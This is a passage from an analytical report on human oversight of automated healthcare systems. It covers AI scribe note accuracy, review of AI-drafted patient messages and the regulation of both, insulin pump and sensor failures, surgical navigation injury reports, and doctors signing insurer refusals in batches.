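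Clinicians' notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Direct comparisons of quality disagree. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 30 raters, who didn't know who had written each note, scored human notes above those of 11 AI scribes in all five test cases. The human writers worked from recordings, presumably without the time pressure of a clinic. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from real appointments and found the opposite, with scores of 37.1 out of 40 for the AI and 34.6 for the clinicians. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate,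 and a reviewer could easily take good organisation as a sign of accuracy.

### What careful review would cost

Hospitals buy scribes mainly to save doctors time and reduce burnout. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working for two months. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Doctors in both scribe groups used the tool in only about a third of visits, which may have reduced the measured effect. They also reported less exhaustion and said they "occasionally" saw clinically significant inaccuracies.

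*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial at the University of Wisconsin in which 66 clinicians started using a scribe in three waves, in random order. Documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. The clinicians were less exhausted, but their professional fulfilment didn't rise significantly. In both trials the participants knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced their answers about exhaustion.

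A larger, non-randomised study found a smaller time saving. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cites its results for 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted an AI scribe. Adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, or 48 seconds per visit if a doctor sees 20 patients in that time.

The 48 seconds saved already account for any checking the doctors did, but the figure doesn't show how careful they were. Reading a 400-word note at 240 words a minute takes 100 seconds. If doctors have been skimming, reading the notes in full could use up all the time saved.

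Extra review time could still be worthwhile. At the Davis rate, 20 drafts contain about one serious error. Suppose doctors catch 35% of these errors, as in the message simulation, and spending an extra 48 seconds on each note raises this to 70%. They would then catch one additional serious error for every 43 minutes of extra review, which is similar to the time it takes to find a patient with sepsis from COMPOSER's alerts. Nobody has shown that an extra 48 seconds would have this effect, but a hospital could test it.

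Doctors might still benefit from AI drafting if they spent the saved time on review. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* quotes one of the five-institution study's authors, who thinks the time saved is too small to explain the fall in burnout that other studies have found. Doctors may mainly value being able to look at the patient instead of the keyboard. If so, a slower check afterwards wouldn't remove that benefit unless the checking wore them out. The greater risk is that hospitals use the saved time for more appointments. In the same study, adopters saw half a patient more per week, a modest increase so far.

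The time saved on messages is even easier to lose. In a study by New York University researchers, clinicians who used a draft replied about 20 seconds faster, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that clinicians at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts, and that the software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered. If a doctor reads ten drafts and uses two, the 40 seconds saved are lost if the doctor spends five seconds on each of the other eight. Researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations at a rural health system concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

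### Rules that rely on the reviewer

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. The California Legislature's *California AB 3030 Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services* (2024) requires each message to include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications* explains that the law does not cover messages about appointments and bills. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

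The exemption makes some sense, because a reply that a doctor has carefully checked is effectively the doctor's own. It also gives clinics a reason to have a person review messages. But the law sets no standard for the review, and patients can't tell whether the doctor checked the reply carefully or just clicked to approve it. If doctors performed as they did in the simulation, most wrong replies would go out with no disclaimer, and patients would have less reason to question them. A law-firm comment on LexBlog raises the concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advises providers to make sure review doesn't become a rubber stamp. Keeping the disclaimer on reviewed messages would cost a clinic almost nothing, and the law doesn't forbid it.

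NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to make sure that users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. It asks more of the deployer than the California law does. The organisation should appoint a clinical safety officer, audit notes regularly and collect its own monitoring data instead of relying on the manufacturer's. The guidance lists automation bias among the risks and warns that the organisation may still be liable for harm, because it can't always pass its duty of care to a supplier.

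The guidance had treated scribes that summarise conversations as probable medical devices, but under MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026), a scribe is not a device if its maker intends it solely to summarise a consultation for a clinician to review and correct. A product that saves its notes without review, works out which tests the patient needs and orders them is a device. As with the FDA's exemption for decision support, the expectation that a clinician will review the output helps keep the software outside device law.

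Britain's Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that these tools do more than transcribe, since they interpret speech and select what matters. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that other critics complain the decision relies on doctors to judge products they aren't trained to assess. The decision leaves more of the checking to hospitals, although device status wouldn't guarantee accurate notes and the lowest class of device doesn't need outside certification. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent to hospital boards the same day, says that users remain responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" whatever a scribe produces, and that contracts should let the hospital check performance when the AI model changes.

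### What a signature proves

A signature shows that someone with the right login approved the text. It establishes who is responsible if something goes wrong, but it is weak evidence that anyone read the note.

Edit logs are an imperfect measure of how carefully doctors review AI drafts. At Davis, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of notes unedited. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words, a spread too wide for the AI's errors alone to explain. Doctors may also have read the notes they left unedited, because they had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. They apparently edited many notes that had nothing wrong with them.

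Edits can also fail to improve a note. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which analyses clinicians' changes to AI-drafted discharge summaries, acknowledges that edits may be purely stylistic or may introduce new errors. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI system interviewed simulated patients and drafted notes for a doctor to approve. The doctors often edited the notes, but independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the quality of care afterwards.

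Logged reading time can show that a doctor didn't read a note, but not that they did. A doctor who signs a 400-word note eight seconds after opening it hasn't read it. If the note stayed open for six minutes, the doctor may have read it carefully or may have been on the phone. A hospital can therefore use logs to find notes that were signed too quickly to have been read, and to notice when a doctor's typical reading time falls from 90 seconds to 20 over a few months. It should be careful about setting a minimum reading time, since doctors would soon learn to leave the note open.

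To measure d, the hospital can plant known errors, as Neely suggests. It could repeat Biro and colleagues' simulation with its own software once or twice a year, in a test system where nothing can reach a patient. If 50 doctors each review a set of 20 drafts containing two planted errors in total, the hospital gets 100 chances to see whether doctors catch an error. The results would show the average for the whole group and which kinds of error doctors miss, but two errors per doctor are too few to tell much about any one of them.

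### Patients, coders, colleagues and a second AI

The doctor who held the conversation is the right person to approve the note, because nobody else in the clinic knows what the patient said. But omissions are harder for doctors to spot than wrong sentences, because they have to remember the visit to notice that something is missing, and the rest of the note still reads smoothly. Clinics therefore have good reason to require a signature on the same day, preferably before the next patient.

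Patients were also in the room, and they know whether anyone examined them, which drugs they take and whether they have diabetes. In one of the Davis drafts, the scribe recorded the spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's, which the patient would probably have spotted at once. Patients are less likely to notice a wrong dose or a misnamed tumour, and many will never open the note. Nobody seems to know how often patients catch a scribe's errors. The 20 patients interviewed in the Wisconsin project described the AI notes as more readable and thorough, but a readable note can be wrong. A clinic that wants patients' help should ask about particular facts, for example by sending them the list of drugs and diagnoses after the visit with a button to report a mistake. Somebody has to answer those reports, and other checks must give the same protection to patients who don't read their notes.

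Coding staff, who assign the billing codes, already read many notes. In Wisconsin, professional coders scored 6,110 notes on how well they supported the final billing diagnosis. AI-drafted notes averaged 6.87 out of 10, and those written by people averaged 5.94. This is an improvement in paperwork but not evidence of accuracy, because coders compare the note with the code and never hear the visit. An invented examination would make the diagnosis look better supported and could lead the clinic to bill for work that nobody did.

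Colleagues need the recording or transcript to audit a sample of notes, because without it they can judge only whether a note makes sense. If each comparison takes ten minutes, 100 notes take about 17 hours. Those notes should contain around five serious errors, which is enough to learn what kinds of error the scribe makes but too few to notice a rise in the serious error rate from 5% to 8%. The Davis method is much quicker, since doctors needed a median of 38 seconds to enter their ratings of a draft. Most still rated fewer than the 20 drafts the hospital had requested.

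A second AI can compare every note with its transcript. Two clinicians checked samples of the errors that Fox and colleagues' AI reviewers had upheld, and agreed with 32 out of 33. It is hard to choose a standard for what counts as an error. Under the lenient standard, nearly every note would carry a warning and cause alert fatigue. Under the strict one, the reviewers dismissed some real errors. A physician judged nine suspected errors that they had rejected and considered all nine genuine. An AI checker also can't detect from the transcript that the speech recognition misheard a drug's name. It works best as an aid that shows the doctor a doubtful sentence next to the matching part of the conversation, with the audio available. The doctor should still read the notes it doesn't flag.

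Somebody also has to monitor the scribe itself. Afshar and Baumann warn that the vendor can change the software without notice, so the tool may not work in week 15 as it did in week 2. Every two weeks, their team tests documentation and usage figures for sudden shifts and investigates any it finds. The overseer here could be the clinical safety officer whom NHS England requires, provided that officer can switch the scribe off.

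### Where a wrong note goes next

A loop that ends at the signature does not cover later uses of the note by other people and systems. Suppose a doctor lowers a patient's metformin dose because of poor kidney function, but the AI scribe writes that the patient should continue the current dose. The doctor misses the error and signs the note. Two weeks later, the patient writes to ask which dose to take. The language model that drafts replies takes the old dose from the note. A colleague covering for the doctor checks the draft against the record, finds that they agree and sends it.

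That colleague did what a careful reviewer should do, but the check failed because the record contained the same error as the draft. The same could happen with a referral letter or discharge summary that AI drafts from earlier notes. Each new document that repeats the wrong dose makes it look better confirmed. NHS England expects AI scribes to start ordering medicines and tests, which would let an error in a note lead more directly to the wrong treatment.

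For notes, the loop should therefore start when the visit is recorded and end when someone has confirmed the main facts with the patient, usually at the next visit. The main point of intervention is still the doctor's review before signing. Doctors should confirm new drugs, changed doses, allergies and examination findings one by one, since a single signature for the whole page makes it easy to skip them. For messages, the loop starts when the patient's message arrives, because a delay in handling it can be as dangerous as a wrong reply. It ends when the patient has a safe answer or, if the symptoms are urgent, when a clinician has spoken to them.

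Hospitals need a separate process for late corrections. If a patient reports three weeks after a visit that the note has the wrong dose, changing the note won't change a letter already sent to a kidney specialist. The hospital needs a record of which letters, orders, codes and AI drafts used the note, and someone responsible for correcting them. It also needs to keep the recording or transcript long enough to settle what the doctor said. Patients may reasonably want their recording deleted quickly, so the hospital has to choose a retention period and tell them what it is. If it deletes the audio as soon as the doctor signs the note, anyone who later suspects an error will have only the note itself as evidence of the visit.

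## Insulin pumps and surgical navigation

A doctor can reread a drafted note before signing it, but nobody can approve every output of an automated insulin pump or a surgical navigation system. The pump adjusts its dose about every five minutes, day and night, and the navigation system can update the displayed position of an instrument inside a patient's head ten times a second. The person wearing the pump is a human on the loop, who can step in if something goes wrong. The surgeon still moves the instrument by hand but relies on a displayed position that nobody has confirmed.

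### How the pump sets a dose

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause a seizure, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis. An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor, a control algorithm and a pump, often with a phone app that shows the readings and gives some control over the pump. The sensor measures glucose through a thin filament under the skin and sends each reading to the algorithm, which predicts the user's glucose and sets the pump's delivery rate. Most systems predict 30 to 60 minutes ahead, according to the 2026 review *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*.

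Control-IQ, the algorithm on pumps from the American company Tandem, predicts 30 minutes ahead. The patient organisation diaTribe lists its responses:

| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces background insulin |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps to the user's preset rate |
| 160 to 180 | Increases background insulin |
| Above 180 | Can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

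A correction dose is a larger amount of insulin given at once. According to Tandem Diabetes Care, the pump calculates the dose that would bring glucose down to 110 and delivers 60% of it. The smaller dose does less harm if the glucose prediction is wrong. If predicted glucose is 240 and one unit of insulin lowers this user's glucose by 50, the full correction would be (240 − 110) ÷ 50 = 2.6 units. The pump would give about 1.6 units, assuming no earlier dose is still working.

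The user still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal so that the pump can calculate a dose for it. The iLet Bionic Pancreas instead needs only the user's weight to start and a rough description of each meal.

### Conventional control and machine learning

Most commercial systems use conventional control methods. One is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which *Coming of age*, a review of the artificial pancreas, describes as a sum of three terms:

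**Insulin rate = A × current gap from target + B × accumulated gap + C × speed of change**

Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of how insulin affects glucose to choose the delivery rate with the best predicted result. Fuzzy logic applies approximate rules drawn from diabetes clinicians' practice. CamAPS FX and Omnipod 5 use model predictive control, while Medtronic's MiniMed 780G combines PID with fuzzy logic.

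It is less clear whether any product uses machine learning to set doses. *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* describes machine learning as a future possibility and notes that companies keep the details of their algorithms secret. The iLet comes closest to a learning system because it adapts to its user, but an algorithm can adapt without machine learning.

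An insulin pump poses the same oversight problem whether it uses a fixed formula or a trained model, because both give the wrong dose if the glucose reading is wrong. Machine learning would make independent dose limits more important, since testers would find it harder to predict how the algorithm responds to unusual readings.

### Limits and fallback

Many algorithms have safety modules that cap the delivery rate or the amount of insulin active in the body, or suspend delivery when glucose is low or falling. There are also limits on who can use a system. The FDA decision on the newest version of Tandem's algorithm, reproduced in Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* (2026), excludes people who weigh less than 20 pounds or need less than five units of insulin a day. Tandem's pump also has alerts for maximum insulin, a sensor out of range and low power.

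If the sensor's signal disappears, the algorithm has no basis for adjusting insulin delivery, so the pump can return to a fixed background rate set by the user and clinic. Omnipod 5 has a manual mode that works without the algorithm, according to another FDA document (Innolitics, 2025). The FDA requires makers of these controllers to show that treatment stays safe when the devices lose contact with each other.

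These protections are stronger against too much insulin than too little. Stopping delivery is the right response to a real drop in blood glucose, but pumps use only fast-acting insulin, so a user who gets none for several hours can develop ketoacidosis. A stopped pump is therefore safe only for a short time. The fallback also depends on the system detecting a problem, and a false reading that arrives on time doesn't trigger it.

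### The user as overseer

The person with diabetes, or a parent if the user is a young child, is the only overseer present for most of the pump's 288 dose decisions a day. At 20 seconds each, approving them all would take 96 minutes a day, and the user would have to wake every five minutes at night. Many faults persist, so the user can catch them without checking every dose. If a sensor goes wrong at 9:00 and the user notices at noon, the pump has made 36 decisions from bad readings, but replacing the sensor protects the later ones. This makes spot checks much more useful here than for mammograms cleared by AI, where finding one missed cancer does little to prevent a miss in the next woman's scan.

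The user also has information that the devices lack, such as whether they feel shaky or thirsty and whether the cannula (the soft tube that carries insulin under the skin) has come loose. UCLH, a London hospital trust, advises users that high glucose is a sign of cannula failure if it doesn't respond to corrections. The pump may record a dose as delivered even though the insulin has leaked onto the skin. A user who suspects this can change the cannula or inject insulin with a pen.

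A clinic that reviews the data every few months can't do any of this in time, but it can better judge the settings. The trial behind the FDA's 2026 decision to allow Control-IQ+ in pregnancy enrolled 91 women. Those assigned to the algorithm used its sleep mode, which has a narrower and lower glucose target, for most of the day. Their background rates and meal settings generally became more aggressive as pregnancy advanced.

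The user is an imperfect overseer because they have to sleep and because very low glucose can impair their judgement. Parents can often follow a child's glucose on their own phones, but if those readings come from the same sensor, having a parent watch them adds no protection against a sensor fault.

### Sensors that read too low

In November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that internal testing had found that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* (2025) puts the number affected at about 3 million. Abbott said it had found and resolved the manufacturing problem.

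By 14 November, ten days before the announcement, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*. By 7 January 2026, injuries had reached 860, with no further deaths, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The FDA classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category.

Suppose a user's true glucose is 250 but the sensor reads 65. A user who controls their own insulin might skip a dose or eat sugar, which are the mistakes the FDA warns about. If the sensor is connected to a pump running Control-IQ, the pump would also stop background insulin, and a user who responded to the low-glucose alarm by eating would push their glucose even higher. The FDA's advice covers people who use these sensors with connected insulin devices, but it gives no separate injury count for them.

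A smaller error would be harder to notice. If the true value is 220 and the display shows 120, no alarm sounds, and the pump continues at the preset rate without giving a correction dose. The user may feel nothing unusual for hours. A cap on insulin wouldn't help in either example, because both errors lead to too little insulin.

A finger-prick test can reveal both errors. The meter measures glucose in a drop of blood on a fresh test strip, so a defect in the sensor doesn't affect it. The two numbers rarely match exactly, since glucose under the skin lags behind glucose in the blood, but a gap of 100 or more when glucose is steady means something is wrong. Sugar on the fingers can make the meter read too high, so users should wash their hands and repeat a surprising test before taking extra insulin.

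The FDA advises people to use a meter when the sensor's readings don't match their symptoms or expectations. This works only if the user already suspects a problem, and a glucose level of 220 mg/dL that the sensor reports as 120 may never make them suspicious. Two routine meter tests a day, 12 hours apart, would limit a persistent fault to 144 dose decisions. Without them, an unnoticed fault could affect about 4,000 over a sensor's two-week life. Some users will refuse the tests, because many chose a sensor to avoid finger-pricks. A bedtime test is probably the most valuable, because the user is about to stop watching the readings for several hours.

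### An app that drained the battery

On 12 February 2024 Tandem released version 2.7 of its t:connect app for iPhones. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* explains how a fault in the app could stop a pump that was otherwise working:

1. The app crashed, and the phone's operating system restarted it automatically.
2. As this cycle repeated, the app and the pump exchanged far more Bluetooth messages than usual.
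3. The extra messages drained the pump's battery.
4. The pump shut down earlier than the user expected, and insulin delivery stopped.

The recall covered 85,863 copies of the app in the United States. By 15 April the FDA had received 224 reports of injury and none of death. The dosing algorithm wasn't at fault, and users might reasonably have thought the app was only a convenient display. As with the X-ray machine upgrades in breast screening, a change to one component disrupted another that nobody had altered.

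Users could see the pump's battery level and its low-power alerts, but they had no obvious reason to connect a falling battery with the phone. At night, they might sleep through an alert. Tandem asked them to update the app, charge the pump fully before bed, start charging after the first low-battery alert, and carry backup supplies for delivering insulin. A finger-prick test would still have worked after the pump stopped and could have shown how urgently the user needed insulin, though it couldn't have predicted the shutdown.

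Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) acknowledged in August that some customers who had installed the first repair, version 2.7.1, were still having early shutdowns. The company released version 2.8.2 on 20 August, more than six months after the faulty version. A user who had followed the original advice to update could easily have stopped watching the battery too soon. Such precautions should stay in place until data from users' pumps show that the repair has worked.

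When Tandem wrote to customers on 26 March, it knew of one injury that had needed medical treatment, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall*. The total of 224 injuries reported three weeks later may reflect a broader definition of injury. The letter probably also led people to report earlier problems that they hadn't connected with the app. Injury reports can therefore rise more sharply than harm.

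### How TruDi guides a surgeon

The TruDi Navigation System helps ear, nose and throat surgeons find their way through the sinuses and the base of the skull. Before the operation, the patient has a CT or MRI scan. The surgeon or an assistant uses a probe to match the patient's face to the scan. A pad creates a weak magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the tip of the instrument. The system calculates the tip's position from that current and displays it on the scan. A tracker on the patient's forehead compensates for head movements.

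The system updates the position ten times a second. An FDA document republished by Innolitics gives an accuracy specification of 2 mm and an average error of 1.2 mm in simulated use. In places, the bone between a sinus and the carotid artery, which supplies the brain, is less than a millimetre thick. The FDA cleared version 3 of TruDi in July 2023 based on bench tests, without requiring clinical data.

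The AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a short, valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. This is separate from the magnetic tracking, so either the suggested route or the instrument's displayed position could be wrong even if the other is right.

### Injury reports after the AI arrived

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) compared reports to the FDA before and after Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to a surgical navigation device. In the device's roughly three years on the market without AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege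 that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked in one patient, and two others allegedly had strokes after damage to a carotid artery.

Both stroke patients are suing and allege that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit also claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters couldn't verify these allegations, and Acclarent denies them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any of the injuries.

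Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but the risk per operation could be the same if surgeons were also using TruDi in nine times as many operations. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using these reports to judge how often events occur or whether they have become more common. Many events go unreported, some incidents lead to several reports, some reports are inaccurate, and the database doesn't include how often people use each device. A report alone doesn't show that the device caused the injury, let alone which part of it did.

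Several known faults could have produced the same kind of report without any error by the AI. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) concerns a software version that displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The FDA attributes this to a change in software design and doesn't mention AI. In 2024 Integra recalled 265 wrongly calibrated suction instruments, according to RegDataLab's *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024). A third recall covered 1,198 adapters because certain combinations of adapter and patient tracker could make the system inaccurate, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025). MedWrench's *FDA Alerts* (2017) reprints a 2017 FDA warning about accuracy problems in surgical navigation, which were known before TruDi had AI.

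The AI could still be at fault. The reports are a good reason to investigate, and Integra could help by publishing the number of operations performed with each software version. Investigators would also need to know which instrument the surgeon was using, whether the AI's path was on the screen, and how far the displayed position was from the true one. With those records, they could distinguish a tracking fault from a bad route, which they can't do from a count of reports.

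### What the surgeon can check

A surgeon can do the equivalent of a finger-prick by touching a bony landmark that is clearly visible through the endoscope, the small camera inside the nose. If the instrument is on the landmark but the screen shows it 4 mm away, the surgeon should stop relying on the display. A check with one instrument doesn't prove that the next is accurate, as the miscalibrated suction tubes show. The surgeon should repeat the check after changing instruments and before working close to an artery, the eye or the brain.

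The AI's proposed path is easier to review because it doesn't change ten times a second. Before the operation, the surgeon can compare it with the scan and approve, change or reject it. Version 3 also lets users correct the labelled anatomy by hand. So even in a fast system, clinicians can review the slower outputs before using them, and hospitals should require this.

If the display becomes unreliable during the operation, the fallback is to stop advancing the instrument, withdraw it if that is safe, and match the patient to the scan again. If this doesn't restore accuracy, the surgeon can continue with the endoscope alone or end the operation. A surgeon who can't operate safely without navigation isn't fit to oversee it, because switching it off would leave the patient without a safe option.

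### In place of approval

For an insulin pump, the loop should start at the sensor and end when the user's glucose responds, because a dose recorded in the pump's log may never have reached the body. The loop should also include the battery and the phone. The point of intervention is when the user can test their blood and override the pump. For surgical navigation, the loop starts with scanning the patient and matching them to the scan, and ends when the surgeon removes the last instrument. The surgeon can intervene at each landmark check.

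Hard limits should work independently of the algorithm, so that an error in its prediction can't remove them. They need to cover too little insulin as well as too much. A pump could prompt the user to do a finger-prick test after withholding insulin for an hour based only on sensor readings. The same test would help with alarms, since an alarm based on a false reading can lead the user to do the wrong thing. False alarms at night can also cause alert fatigue.

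Training has to include practice with the fallback. A user who has read about insulin pens but hasn't injected for three years may struggle if the pump fails at night. Clinics could ask users to spend a day without automation once or twice a year, using in-date backup supplies, much as airline pilots practice manual flying. The FDA requires manufacturers to have a suitable training plan, but a plan doesn't show that users can still carry out the steps years later.

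Users and surgeons can catch a fault in front of them, but only the manufacturer is likely to see a pattern across thousands of devices. For automated insulin controllers, the FDA requires logs of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, and a plan for how the makers of the connected devices will divide complaints and investigations. The first year after authorisation needs particular attention, because a study cited by Reuters linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within that year. Hospitals and patients shouldn't count on the regulator to find problems first, since about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key FDA unit left or lost their jobs in 2025.

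Manufacturers also need to monitor more than injuries. Suppose Tandem had first released its app to 1% of the affected users, or about 860 people. At the reported rate of 224 injuries among 85,863 copies, only about two would have been hurt, which is too few to stand out. A drop in battery life would probably have shown up in many more of their pumps, and Tandem could have stopped the release before the other 85,000 users installed it.

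## Insurers' decisions on coverage

People who wear insulin pumps want to catch the pump's errors, because they are the ones who would fall ill. But when a doctor reviews refusals for a health insurer, the insurer may save money if a wrong refusal stands. American insurers use software in many decisions about what to pay for, and two systems have led to class-action lawsuits. Cigna's PxDx checks bills after treatment. UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility.

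### From the clinic's request to the letter

Under prior authorisation, a clinic must get the insurer's approval before a treatment to be sure of payment. This has a legitimate purpose. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, estimates that 25% of health spending is wasted, and unnecessary operations also harm patients.

Suppose a doctor wants to operate on a patient's knee. The clinic's software assembles a request from diagnosis and procedure codes and pages of the patient's record, then sends it through an online portal or by fax. At the insurer, extraction software picks out facts from the pages, such as earlier treatments. Rule-based software then checks those facts against the insurer's criteria, and a predictive model may estimate how much care the patient will need or how likely the request is to fail. If the software doesn't approve the request, it goes to a nurse or a medical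 director (a doctor who works for the insurer). The patient receives a letter and can appeal, first to the insurer and later to an outside reviewer or, in Medicare, a judge.

An error early in the review process can make a refusal look justified. If the criteria require six weeks of physiotherapy and the extraction software misses the note about it on page 14 of a fax, the request will appear to fail the criteria. The medical director would have to open the original pages to notice the missed note.

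### Denials signed in batches

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is Cigna's system for reviewing claims after treatment, whereas prior authorisation takes place before it. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one necessary. If the codes on a bill match the list, the software approves payment. If they don't, a medical director signs a refusal. The news organisation ProPublica obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files.

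At that speed, the 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of nearly 80 doctors for the two months.

Cigna had previously paid many such bills unchecked, because a conventional review can cost a few hundred dollars, often more than the bill. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, less than a conventional review can cost, so the saving depended on skipping those reviews.

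One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected a deficiency because of his bone pain. The test confirmed it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

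Cigna (2023) called the media coverage inaccurate. It said that PxDx is used for about 50 low-cost procedures, uses no AI and can't deny anyone care because the treatment has already happened. In a longer statement, Cigna added that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, that clinics can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and that the savings go to its clients, mainly employers. If that rate held in the two months that ProPublica examined, PxDx checked about five million claims.

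Several of these points are fair. Most of the sums are small, and a clinic that typed the wrong code can quickly fix the mistake by resubmitting the claim. But resubmission doesn't help a patient whose correct diagnosis isn't on the list. Whether the software counts as AI makes little difference to the oversight. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't find an error that the codes don't reveal, so *d* in the formula for errors that get through was close to zero.

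Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 the judge let part of the case continue. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that Cigna couldn't read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (quoted in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he took most of the plaintiffs' allegations as true.

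In the same ruling, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California removed three of the six plaintiffs from the claims about PxDx. Cigna presented evidence that every PxDx refusal produces a particular letter and that these three had received none. They had no evidence to the contrary, which illustrates how hard it is for patients to find out how software handled their claims. Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). It proposed deadlines of 29 October for the plaintiffs to request class certification and 11 January 2027 for Cigna to reply. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

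### Predicted days in a nursing facility

nH Predict affects care that patients are still receiving. It comes from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company that manages care after hospital stays for several insurers. Many of its cases involve Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's own Medicare plan. The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a monthly amount for each member, however much care that person needs, so the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend.

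According to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, the tool compares a patient with similar people in millions of records to predict what care the patient will need and for how long. Patients and their advocates noticed that payment often stopped on the predicted day. Ken Drost, 87, was recovering from hip surgery when his insurer moved to end coverage after the predicted 16 days, although he still needed help to get out of bed. He stayed another week, which cost $2,624, and the insurer agreed to pay just before his third appeal. Judith Sullivan, 76, could walk only a few feet when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying. She stayed another 18 days, which cost $10,406, and lost all three of her appeals, the last before a judge.

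A matching date doesn't prove that the software made the decision, because a good prediction should often match the day a patient is ready to leave. How naviHealth managed its staff is stronger evidence. The news site STAT found that naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days and later within 1%, according to a summary by the Association of Health Care Journalists (2024). The company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when staff argued that a patient needed longer. Employees who didn't keep close to the predictions risked dismissal, according to the Online Journalism Awards entry for STAT's series.

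STAT reporters Ross and Herman describe a case in which the predicted stay was 16.6 days. A case manager with 60 such patients would have about 1,000 predicted days in total, and a 1% target would allow ten extra days across all 60. One patient who needed 18 more days, as Sullivan did, would exceed that allowance unless others left earlier than predicted.

UnitedHealth says that clinicians make every final refusal and that the predictions are only estimates. In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict replaced physicians. But a doctor could sign every refusal even if the target determined most of them. In SCHUFA, the EU court reasoned that a score counts as the decision if others draw strongly on it, which would fit that arrangement well.

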